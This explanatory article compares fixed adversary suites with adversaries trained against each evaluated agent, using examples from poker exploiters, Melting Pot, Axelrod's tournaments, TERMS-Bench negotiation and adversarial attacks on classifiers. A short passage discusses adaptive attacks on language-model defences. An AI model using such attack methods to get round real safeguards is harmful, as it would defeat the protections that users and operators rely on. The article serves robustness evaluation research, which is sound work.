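# Fixed adversary suites and adversaries retrained against each evaluated agent

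## Two ways to choose the adversary in a test

Adversarial testing measures how well an AI agent holds up against opponents chosen or built to make it fail. The agent under test, called the evaluated agent, does not learn during the test. Any other agent in the same game is a co-player, and a co-player is an adversary if someone picked or trained it to make the evaluated agent do badly or to profit at its expense. Testers either use a fixed suite, which is a stored set of adversaries that every evaluated agent faces, or train a new adversary against each evaluated agent. Researchers have used both methods on game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models, and the two can give sharply different results for the same agent.

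Solly is an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit occurs across everyone's hidden hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained Solly by self-play and tested it in a small two-player version with three-digit hands. In 1,000 hands against each model, Solly won $19 per 100 hands from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $9 per 100 from the reasoning model o3. They then froze a copy of Solly and trained a small neural network for a million steps solely to beat that copy. Against this opponent, Solly lost $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3. The language models make a mild suite because nobody chose them for their ability to beat Solly, but the results against them give no hint that a small network could learn to do so.

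### Policies, payoffs and exploitability

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a player can take next, given everything the player has observed so far. In a game between two policies, each receives a payoff, such as chips, dollars, or 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The expected payoff to the evaluated agent p against the adversary s, written u(p, s), is the average over the luck of the cards and both players' random choices.

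In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Two-player poker, chess and Go all have this form. (Where both sides can gain, hurting an agent and profiting from it become different aims.) A best response to p is the policy that earns its owner the most against p, which in a zero-sum game also leaves p with the least. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the expected payoff that a player can guarantee however the opponent plays. Exploitability is the distance between that value and what p gets against a best response:

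exploitability of p = value of the game − (minimum of u(p, s) over all adversaries s)

In games where the two seats differ, such as poker, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages exploitability over both seats. An agent with zero exploitability may not win much, but no opponent can reduce its expected payoff below the value of the game.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go around 10^170, so testers must use substitutes for the exact best response in those games. Even when exact exploitability can be computed, Timbers and colleagues point out that it is the same for a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play as for a program that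 always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

### What each test measures

A fixed suite S gives two scores. One is the mean of u(p, s) over the stored adversaries, and the other is the minimum, the agent's result against whichever stored adversary hurts it most. Training a new adversary gives a single score. Call the training recipe R and the attack budget B, where the budget covers the computation, queries, games or human time allowed for the search. If R finds the adversary s′ within B, the score is u(p, s′). Both methods stand in for a quantity that nobody can usually compute, the true minimum of u(p, s) over all adversaries. They relate to it as follows:

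- suite mean ≥ suite minimum ≥ true minimum
- payoff against the found adversary s′ ≥ true minimum

This holds because the stored adversaries and s′ all belong to the set of all adversaries, and the minimum over a set is never greater than the value at any of its members.

So a bad score from either test proves that the agent has a weakness, within sampling error. A good score can mean either that the agent is strong or that the adversary is weak, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in image classification, where the adversary makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker needs only one method that works, but a defender must show that no method can. Only a proof about all adversaries guarantees a minimum level of performance.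 Such proofs exist for some classifiers, but according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), they generally cover only small changes to a specific set of images.

More random sampling does not reliably find rare failures either. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure. An average over many ordinary opponents can miss such failures for the same reason.

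The gap between the two methods can be large. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition against a program that uses a bot's own policy to work out which cards it is likely to hold, then picks the best move one step ahead. In matches against each other, the top three bots of 2016 had been separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the forced opening bets). The program won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every bot it faced, including that year's second- and third-placed bots, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

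The same experiments include a failed search. Another bot used full information about its cards but only four betting options. Within those four options, an exact best response wins 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, but Lisý and Bowling's program lost 536. Judged by that run alone, the bot would have seemed safe. With 56 betting options in the last two rounds, the program won 2,403. The inequalities don't guarantee that an agent will score lower against the adversary found by a search than its minimum score against the suite, and a poor search can easily return an adversary weaker than one already in the suite.

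Small games let researchers measure this shortfall exactly. In Leduc, a toy version of poker, Timbers and colleagues trained a neural-network adversary against an agent that plays at random, and it reached 86% of the exact figure. In other games, testers try to tighten the bound by searching harder. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a test bed for competitive Pokémon, recommends repeated training runs when the adversary does not win every game. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) builds three adversaries by different methods and keeps the strongest. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact best responses in two small poker games, and in larger games trains a new adversary for 10,000 updates. Results should include the length of training, because an agent going unbeaten means little unless readers know how long the search lasted.

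*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an adversary as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that adversary causes. In the paper's experiments, stronger attacks reversed the ranking of two defended image classifiers, cutting one's accuracy from 75% to 0% while the other's stayed at about 47%.

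### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the suite holds two adversaries, "always rock" and "always paper". An agent that always plays paper beats the first and draws with the second, so it averages 0.5. An agent that mixes the three moves uniformly averages 0, so always-paper looks like the better player on this suite.

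Suppose we train a separate adversary against each rock-paper-scissors agent. If the agent always plays paper, any competent training method will learn to play scissors, so the agent scores −1. An agent that plays all three moves with equal probability scores 0 on average, whatever the adversary plays.

| Evaluated agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Suite mean (rock, paper) | Suite minimum (rock, paper) | True minimum |
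|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Uniform mixer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table's middle row shows what happens if a developer tunes an agent to this suite. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities a, b and c, it earns b − c against always-rock and c − a against always-paper, so its suite mean is (b − a)/2. That is largest when b = 1, which makes always-paper the best possible agent by the suite mean. A more careful developer might maximise the suite minimum instead. The best agent then plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which earns 1/3 a game against both stored adversaries but loses 2/3 a game to always-scissors. Both tuned agents lose to always-scissors because the suite doesn't include it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing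 Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of overfitting as a reason to replace its benchmark opponent with the reigning champion whenever candidates stop improving against it.

The trained adversary must search thoroughly enough to find an agent's weakness. If its training recipe tried one move at random and then stopped, it would miss scissors two times in three, and always-paper would pass. The adversary also must not know an agent's next throw, or it would win every game and no agent could pass. For defences that randomise, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the randomness but not the draws, and the same rule makes sense here.

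Adding "always scissors" to the suite fixes it. The minimum for always-paper drops to −1, and the suite minimum now equals the true minimum for every possible agent, because the payoff against an adversary that mixes moves is an average of the payoffs against the three pure ones. Training a new adversary therefore adds nothing. However, the suite mean is now 0 for every agent, good or bad, so the tester can find the flaw only by reading the minimum.

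Judging agents by their mean score can still be reasonable. The uniform mixer only ties with always-rock, which is easy to beat. A tester who knew that the agent would meet only opponents who play rock or paper would be right to choose always-paper.

### Why large games have no complete suite

A complete suite needs a best response to each agent it will ever test, but not necessarily every strategy in the game. The tester has to store these responses before seeing the agents. Three entries are enough for rock-paper-scissors. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 pure strategies (fixed choices of move for every position) that differ in behaviour, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

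Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, like the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Each player places its opening stones on its own half of the board, as a code that identifies its strategy. Both players then look up who should win in an agreed table, and play to produce that result. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can include a strategy that beats every other member of the cycle except one. In their version, the one member that beats this strategy loses to all the rest, so a tester who stored only adversaries with good records would discard the only one that could beat it.

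Nobody plays Go like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that the strategies in these huge cycles are weak. They also hypothesize that such cycles generally shrink as play gets stronger, and samples of roughly 1,000 agents per game are consistent with this. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants a suite of strong, varied players. It is less reassuring when the adversary is an exploiter, an agent trained to find weaknesses in one particular opponent, because an exploiter can play very badly against everyone else.

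### Frozen, retrained and tailored adversaries

A frozen adversary, the kind in a fixed suite, has a policy that no longer changes. So far "a new adversary" has meant either a retrained adversary or a tailored one. A retrained adversary comes from a set recipe that the tester runs again on each evaluated agent. Solly's opponent fits this description, since it came from a standard learning algorithm and the researchers found nothing more with their main variation, a larger network. A tailored adversary comes from a recipe that somebody redesigns after studying the evaluated agent.

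In image classification, measured robustness can depend heavily on whether an attack is only rerun on each model or also tailored to it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs a new search on each classifier but uses the same four attacks with the same settings every time. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on the models that people submit. One model kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.40% when the leaderboard's maintainers restarted one of the four attacks 30 times instead of once. Whether that counts as a new method or only a bigger budget is debatable, and the line between retrained and tailored adversaries will often be this unclear. But the extra restarts weren't part of the standard settings, so someone had to notice that this model needed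 them.

Much of the disagreement about testing comes from calling both kinds of test "adaptive". Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of it. Developers have also reported reruns of old attacks as adaptive evaluations, because a rerun comes after the defence and uses the model's internals, even though it isn't tailored to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had passed a test described as adaptive. Developers had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Redesigned attacks substantially cut the accuracy of all thirteen.

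Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is false for retrained attacks, since AutoAttack is automatic by design, but later work could confirm or refute it for tailored ones. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tried to clarify the vocabulary by proposing "adapted" for attacks with full knowledge of a defence and the tools to bypass it, but "adaptive" has remained in use. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin criticise developers for testing the defences of language models with stored attack strings or weak automatic searches that ignore how the defence works. The adaptive attacker they ask for is a tailored one with a large budget.

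## The case for a fixed suite that every agent meets

When each agent faces a different adversary, one agent may score better only because its adversary was weaker. People who favour fixed suites start from this problem. If every agent meets the same stored adversaries under the same conditions, a difference in score can come only from the agents or from chance, and a tester can greatly reduce the part due to chance.

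Negotiation illustrates what goes wrong without a fixed adversary. Researchers have usually had one language model haggle with another and counted how often they reached a deal. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody knows what the second model wanted or how it chose its offers, so a bad deal could be either model's fault. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the second model with a program whose goals and rules the tester knows completely.

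A round robin, in which the models all play one another, has a related drawback, because each model's average depends on which others take part. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. They learned more than they could have by testing against a single opponent, such as which models push others into loss-making deals, but adding a sixth model would change the averages.

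### How TERMS-Bench works

The evaluated agent plays buyer or seller and bargains over a single price. Its co-player, which the benchmark calls the counterpart, has a price limit (the most it will pay or the least it will accept), a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees none of these and has to infer them from offers and messages.

The counterpart's rules are fixed, but its moves are not. After its opening offer, it sets each new price like this:

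next price = last price − λ × (last price − private limit) + a small random error

The fraction λ is larger for an urgent counterpart and smaller for an aggressive one. A seller who last asked for $100 and will go no lower than $60 asks for about $90 next if λ is 0.25. λ also depends on how much the agent has just conceded, so two agents with different bargaining styles will see different prices from the same counterpart.

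Zhang and colleagues use three situations, or regimes. In "overlap", the buyer's limit is above the seller's, so some prices suit both. "Urgency-shift" keeps those limits but makes the counterpart more impatient. In "no-deal", no price suits both and the agent should walk away. They cross these regimes with six families of counterpart:

| Family | What mainly drives its offers | What its messages give away |
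|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its private limit, urgency and stance | Honest hints |
| Taciturn | Its private limit, urgency and stance | Very little |
| Expressive | The agent's recent moves | Honest hints |
| Strategic | The agent's recent moves | Very little |
| Stochastic | Its rules plus heavy noise | Weak hints |
| Adversarial | Hardball rules, usually with an aggressive stance | Pressure |

Each of the 18 combinations gets 100 episodes, which makes 1,800 per agent. The agent is the buyer in half of them and the seller in the other half, and it opens the bidding in half of the episodes in each role. Without this balance, an agent could look good just because it opened more often.

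The program chooses the counterpart's move, and GPT-5.2, a language model, then writes the message, so the language model can't change a price or accept a deal. Bergemann and colleagues also separate offers from talk, because software can't reliably tell whether a price in a chat message is a binding offer or a passing remark. The wording may still sway the evaluated agent, so repeating the test exactly requires the same language model too.

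Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, all closed more than nine in ten of the possible deals, but their average share of the surplus (the gap between the two limits) ran from 0.52 to 0.69, a difference that counting deals would have hidden. The counterpart families also help explain the losses. Every model's share was between 0.009 and 0.063 lower against counterparts that gave honest hints than against matching ones that gave away little. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages lead models to concede too much. That explanation would have been hard to reach if each model had faced its own opponent.

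Knowing the counterpart's rules also lets the tester calculate the best score any agent could get against it. Claude Opus 4.6, which took the largest share of the surplus, reached 76% of that score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with real ones from 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models changed little (a rank correlation of 0.90), which is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the invented prices. The counterpart's rules stayed the same, though, so the ranking might still change against a new kind of opponent.

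### Pairing on seeds

A random seed is a number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. TERMS-Bench reuses its seeds across agents, so in episode 700, for example, every agent meets a counterpart with the same limit, urgency, stance and opening harshness. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) similarly reuses seeds in a simulation of six countries bargaining over tariffs, where the seed fixes when economic shocks arrive.

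The benefit comes from comparing two agents episode by episode. Suppose that agents A and B earn these shares of the surplus in four episodes:

| Episode | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy counterpart) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 4 (hard counterpart) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If these scores came from separate random draws, the standard error of the 0.05 difference would be about 0.18, because Agent A might have drawn easier counterparts. But both agents met the same four, so only the last column matters, and its standard error is about 0.026. An unpaired test would need nearly fifty times as many episodes to be this precise.

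Real agents' scores are rarely so closely correlated. If two agents' scores vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ across episodes, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference between them by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the standard error, as would running four times as many episodes. In TERMS-Bench, the top scores have 95% margins of about ±0.014, so the margin on the difference between two such models would be about ±0.02 without pairing and ±0.01 with pairing at a correlation of 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the runner-up, GLM-5.1, by 0.008, so the order of the top two would be uncertain even with the smaller margin.

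Pairing doesn't help if the agents' scores are unrelated, and it probably helps less in long games, where different choices soon lead to different situations. It also helps only partly when the test trains a new adversary for each agent, because even if the tester reuses the seeds, each adversary learns from different games and ends up with a different policy.

### Repeat tests, low cost and ordinary attackers

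A stored suite lets a developer check old failures after every update. On TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 took 0.606 of the surplus, up from 0.531 for GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 0.660, down from 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's drop can't be due to a tougher opponent, because both versions faced the same 1,800 episodes. If a new adversary were trained against each version, a drop like this could just mean that the second search found a stronger adversary.

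Fixed suites also take little compute to reuse. Dewey and colleagues would need another training run to test a second agent the way they tested Solly. With a stored suite, testing another agent only requires playing the games. This makes it practical to test dozens of agents, or every saved version of one agent.

Defenders of fixed suites expect most attackers to copy known tricks, because finding a new exploit takes skill and money and copying takes neither. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit to a known trick that one opponent in five uses, and would lose 10 units to an undiscovered exploit that only one opponent in a thousand could find. The average loss per encounter is 0.2 units from the known trick and 0.01 from the exploit, so the developer should fix the known trick first. This reasoning holds as long as the exploit stays rare. Once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it, and a suite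 that omits it will give a misleading picture of the risk. The share of attackers who copy has to be measured separately, because suite scores don't show it.

### Melting Pot and its contest

If developers can study a suite, they can tune their agents to it, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) adapts a remedy from image recognition, where researchers keep the test pictures out of training. Melting Pot is a collection of simple video-game worlds for two to sixteen players. Developers can train freely in these worlds, but not with the "background population", the stored bots that their agents will meet in the test. The first version had 21 worlds and about 85 test scenarios, each pairing a world with a set of bots. Some scenarios place a few evaluated agents among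 many bots, and others place a few bots among many evaluated agents.

To make a bot, a designer first decides how it should behave and rewards it directly for that behavior. In Clean Up, where players harvest berries but someone has to clean the river, one bot cleans only if others are cleaning. The designer then trains the bots alongside other agents, including some likely to resemble the agents under test, so that the bots can cope with unfamiliar agents. Finally, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the designer rejects any that don't behave as intended. Some of these bots are adversaries, but many test whether an agent can work with strangers.

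The hidden bots had not been trained against the agents being tested, but they still exposed weaknesses that did not show in the agents' training scores. In two of the games, some agents that had learned to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play on the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, and bots that defected exploited them.

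Leibo and colleagues trained exploiters against the bots, for up to a billion steps each, to estimate the highest possible score in each scenario. Some of these searches failed to reach that score, as one of Lisý and Bowling's did in poker. In King of the Hill, for example, the bots were so strong that the exploiters struggled to learn, and agents trained by self-play scored higher.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest tested how well hiding the bots works when prize money is at stake. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants could study 22 public scenarios in four worlds, including the bots' code. The organisers held back another 51 scenarios, but for ten days they let teams submit agents to 12 of these, see their scores and make changes. Each team then chose up to three of its existing submissions for the final, which used all 51. Of the 23 teams in the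 final, 8 beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents. The rules included ways to tell its own agents from the bots and avoid being zapped, and the team refined them by watching how they did. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. Since the score counted only the payoffs of a team's own agents, some entries also attacked the bots. In one video, two agents kill the only bot and then share its territory.

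Trivedi and colleagues concluded that entrants had overfitted despite the hidden scenarios, perhaps because these were too similar to the public ones. The designers had made both sets in the same way, so a team that learned the patterns they shared was well prepared for the final. Teams could also see their scores on 12 of the final scenarios, which probably added to the overfitting.

A later analysis fits what the organisers saw in the videos. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used labels describing what each scenario demanded, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, to estimate each entry's abilities. The higher-scoring entries stood out mostly in scenarios that made no such demand, and some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since only seven of the 16 labels were usable and the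 method predicted some entries too poorly to include them.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes the best-known test of what happens when entrants study the previous field, a pair of computer tournaments built on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each pair of programs plays many rounds, so a program can reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves. The entries make up the field, and every program plays all of them.

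Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won with an average of 504 points over 200 rounds, where constant mutual cooperation earns 600. The top eight programs were the eight that never defected first. Their order depended largely on how they did against two of the other programs, so a slightly different field could have produced a different winner.

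Someone who knew the field could also have beaten it. Axelrod found three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it out as a sample to show people the format.

Axelrod gave entrants to the second tournament the full analysis of the first, including the programs that would have won. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which finished only 24th of the 62 entries. Other entrants had expected forgiving programs and designed theirs to exploit them. One of these, Tester, is included in Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. It defects on the first move, and if the opponent doesn't retaliate, it soon defects on every other move. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against Tester.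 It averages 1.5 points a round while Tester averages 4. Tit for tat retaliates right after the first defection, and Tester then cooperates.

Tester didn't do well either, finishing 46th out of 63, counting the random program. Tit for tat, which its author had re-entered unchanged, won again.

Tit for two tats would have won against the old field but did much worse against the new one, so changing the opponents caught a strategy that suited only the old ones. That is encouraging for people who want to refresh a suite. Tit for tat's second win is weaker evidence that it is good in general. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that many second-round entrants had designed programs to resemble tit for tat or to get along with it, which gave it a friendly field.

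Knight and colleagues could check this because the code for the second-round entries survived, unlike the code from the first tournament. They reran the tournament 25,000 times with fresh random draws. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31%. Every program in 1980 had faced the same conditions, but one set of random draws wasn't enough to settle which program was best, so a suite needs many seeds, all shared across agents.

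Knight and colleagues also put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, where the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the top 15 were strategies trained by a computer. When they reran the original field with one move in a hundred flipped at random, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

A small suite can still summarize a larger one well. Axelrod found that scores against five of the second-round programs, including Tester, accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall scores, and for 96% in the reruns. Five well-chosen opponents could therefore replace all 63 if the aim is to predict an agent's average score against that same field. These results don't suggest that five opponents would reveal an agent's worst weakness.

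### Hiding, refreshing and reporting the worst result

Defenders of fixed suites accept that developers will tune to whatever they can see, and they have three main answers. The first is to hide part of the suite. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes how the successor to the Melting Pot contest did this again with language-model agents, giving entrants feedback on public scenarios and then testing their agents on held-out ones. The earlier contest suggests two stricter rules: practice scenarios shouldn't reappear in the final, and the hidden opponents should differ in kind from the public ones, ideally because different people designed them. Outsiders can't rerun a hidden test, but publishing the hidden opponents once they are no longer in use would solve much of that problem.

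Supporters of a fixed suite would also refresh it. Leibo and colleagues planned to train new background populations with better learning methods as these appeared, and Melting Pot has since grown to more than 250 scenarios. Scores against new opponents aren't directly comparable with old scores, so testers should run some of the old agents on the new suite and keep a few of the old opponents in it. DeepMind similarly kept a fixed set of validation agents for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar to track progress while the training opponents kept changing.

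Finally, the tester should report an agent's lowest score against any opponent as well as its mean score. Trivedi and colleagues said that, in hindsight, ranking teams on each world separately would have stopped them from winning by doing well on only a few worlds. In TERMS-Bench, most models earned their lowest surplus against the adversarial family, which an average over all six families partly hides.

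The minimum score across families tends to be too low because each family's score is noisy. Each TERMS-Bench family has 200 episodes in which a deal is possible, so each family score has a standard error of about 0.018. If a model were equally good against all six families, its lowest score would be about 0.02 below its true level on average. Testers can avoid this bias by using half of the seeds to find the worst family and the other half to measure the score against it.

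The adversarial family also isn't necessarily the worst opponent a model could meet. It bargains hard against everyone, but Zhang and colleagues set its rules in advance and didn't train it to beat any of the 13 models.

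## The case for a new adversary for each agent

Calling an agent robust is a claim about the worst opponent it could meet. People who want a new adversary for each agent argue that a fixed suite can't test this claim, because the opponent that hurts one agent most may hardly hurt another. In poker, for example, bluffing loses money against a player who always calls and makes money against one who folds too often. A tester who stored opponents before seeing either player would have to guess which mistake to punish. Timbers and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier research on games often judged agents by their results in ordinary play instead of looking for the worst case.

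The alternative to a fixed suite is to train a new opponent to beat each finished agent. This training can fail to find the agent's mistakes, but it isn't limited to the mistakes that a suite's designers expected.

### Training an exploiter

The tester first freezes the agent by fixing its network weights and anything else that affects its play, such as how long it may search before each move and how much randomness it uses to choose one.

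The tester can then treat the agent as part of the game's rules. Suppose the game is in situation s and the exploiter makes move a. The agent makes move b with probability p(b | s), and the rules then lead to situation s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). For the exploiter, the chance of ending up in s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over all the agent's possible moves. The agent's choices are now just another source of chance, like the cards of a blackjack dealer who must follow the house rules. With several frozen co-players, the sum runs over all their combined moves. What remains is a one-player problem, which researchers call a Markov decision process and for which they have many standard algorithms. In games with hidden cards the exploiter can't see all of s, so it works from the record of everything it has observed.

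Exploiting a frozen agent is much easier than becoming a strong player. In self-play, each side's improvement changes what the other has to learn, but a frozen agent never adapts. An exploiter also doesn't need to be hard to exploit. A strong poker player bluffs just often enough that opponents can't profit from it, but as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, an exploiter doesn't need that balance. This helps explain how Dewey and colleagues beat Solly, which had trained on billions of hands, with a network of only three hidden layers of 64 units.

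Many exploiters learn by trial and error. They play many games against the frozen agent, usually choosing the move that has worked best so far and sometimes a random one, and adjust their networks to favour moves that lead to higher rewards. Others search before each move, using the agent's policy to predict its replies and picking the move with the best predicted outcome. If the seats in a game differ, the tester can train a separate exploiter for each seat.

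Finally, the tester freezes the exploiter too, turns off its random exploration and measures its winnings on new games. New games matter because testers often train several exploiters and keep the best one, which creates the same bias as picking an agent's worst result from a suite. With a standard error of $3 per 100 hands, as in Solly's test, the luckiest of ten exploiters with no real edge would appear to win an average of about $4.60 per 100 hands.

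Results also depend on how much of the agent the exploiter can see. If it sees only the agent's outputs, meaning the moves it makes in play, it has to treat the agent as a black box and learn from experience. With access to the policy, the exploiter can look up how likely the agent would be to make each move in any situation, including with cards it doesn't currently hold. When the agent bets, the exploiter can then work out which hands it probably has. Access to the weights provides all of this and also lets the exploiter start training from a copy of the agent's own networks. (For an image classifier, the weights also let an attacker calculate which small changes to a picture will mislead it most.)

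### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling's poker program, which won more than three big blinds per hand from every tournament bot it faced, relies on access to the policy. They call the method local best response. It involves no training, only a calculation at each turn:

1. The program keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the bot could hold. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by how often the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
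2. It finds w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again, by dealing out every possible set of remaining shared cards.
3. It values calling at w × pot − (1 − w) × c, where c is the cost of calling.
4. For each bet of size a, it uses the bot's policy to find f, the chance that the bot folds, and w′, its own chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)].
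5. It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if no option is worth more than zero.

Suppose the pot holds 4 big blinds, calling costs nothing and the program has a 40% chance of winning. Calling is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If the bot folds 60% of the time to a bet of 4, and the program beats the remaining hands only 25% of the time, betting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4) = 2.0. The program bluffs because this bot folds often enough to make betting worth more than calling.

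Local best response is a legal strategy that doesn't use the bot's actual cards, so the true best response must win at least as much against the bot. It can win much more, because local best response looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, with 200 big blinds on each side, the best response waits until all the shared cards are out and bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half of the hands and wins three-quarters of those, which earns 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 when Lisý and Bowling let it bet from the start, because it went all in as soon as it was a slight favourite. When they made it wait until the last two of the four betting rounds, it earned 49.

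Waiting also helped against the tournament bots. The table shows how many big blinds per hand the program won from two University of Alberta bots (the Hyperboreans) and from Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016.

| What the program could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Choose from 56 bets in all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
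| Bet the pot or everything, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 |
| Choose from 56 bets, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the tournament, but the program's best setting won more from Slumbot (4.02) than from Act1 (3.30). Both figures are lower bounds, so it isn't certain that Slumbot is the more exploitable of the two. When the program could bet from the first round, it won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. Other evidence also suggests that match results are a poor guide to exploitability. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers found no discernible relationship between match results and exploitability in limit hold'em, where they can compute exploitability exactly.

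The 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, is missing because its developers couldn't support the test before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, since it had saved disk space by playing its most likely move instead of a random mix.

An exploiter can also help locate the cause of a weakness. All four bots simplify the game by grouping similar hands and planning for only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets another amount, the bot treats it as a similar bet that it has planned for. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the bots' poor results to this translation, but Lisý and Bowling's experiments suggest that the grouping of hands is mainly responsible. The program used only bets that the two Hyperboreans had planned for, so no translation was needed, and it still won 4.74 and 4.79 big blinds per hand from them.

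### Adding learned search

Local best response values each position as if nobody would bet again, a rule of thumb from poker. ISMCTS-BR, the method of Timbers and colleagues, learns to value positions instead. Before each move, the exploiter samples possible hidden cards and plays many lines of the game forward, using the agent's own policy to choose the agent's replies. A neural network estimates the value of the resulting positions. It trains on the exploiter's own games, so the search improves as training continues. Timbers and colleagues compared the method with local best response on simple poker strategies and used it in other zero-sum games, including against agents modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and Go.

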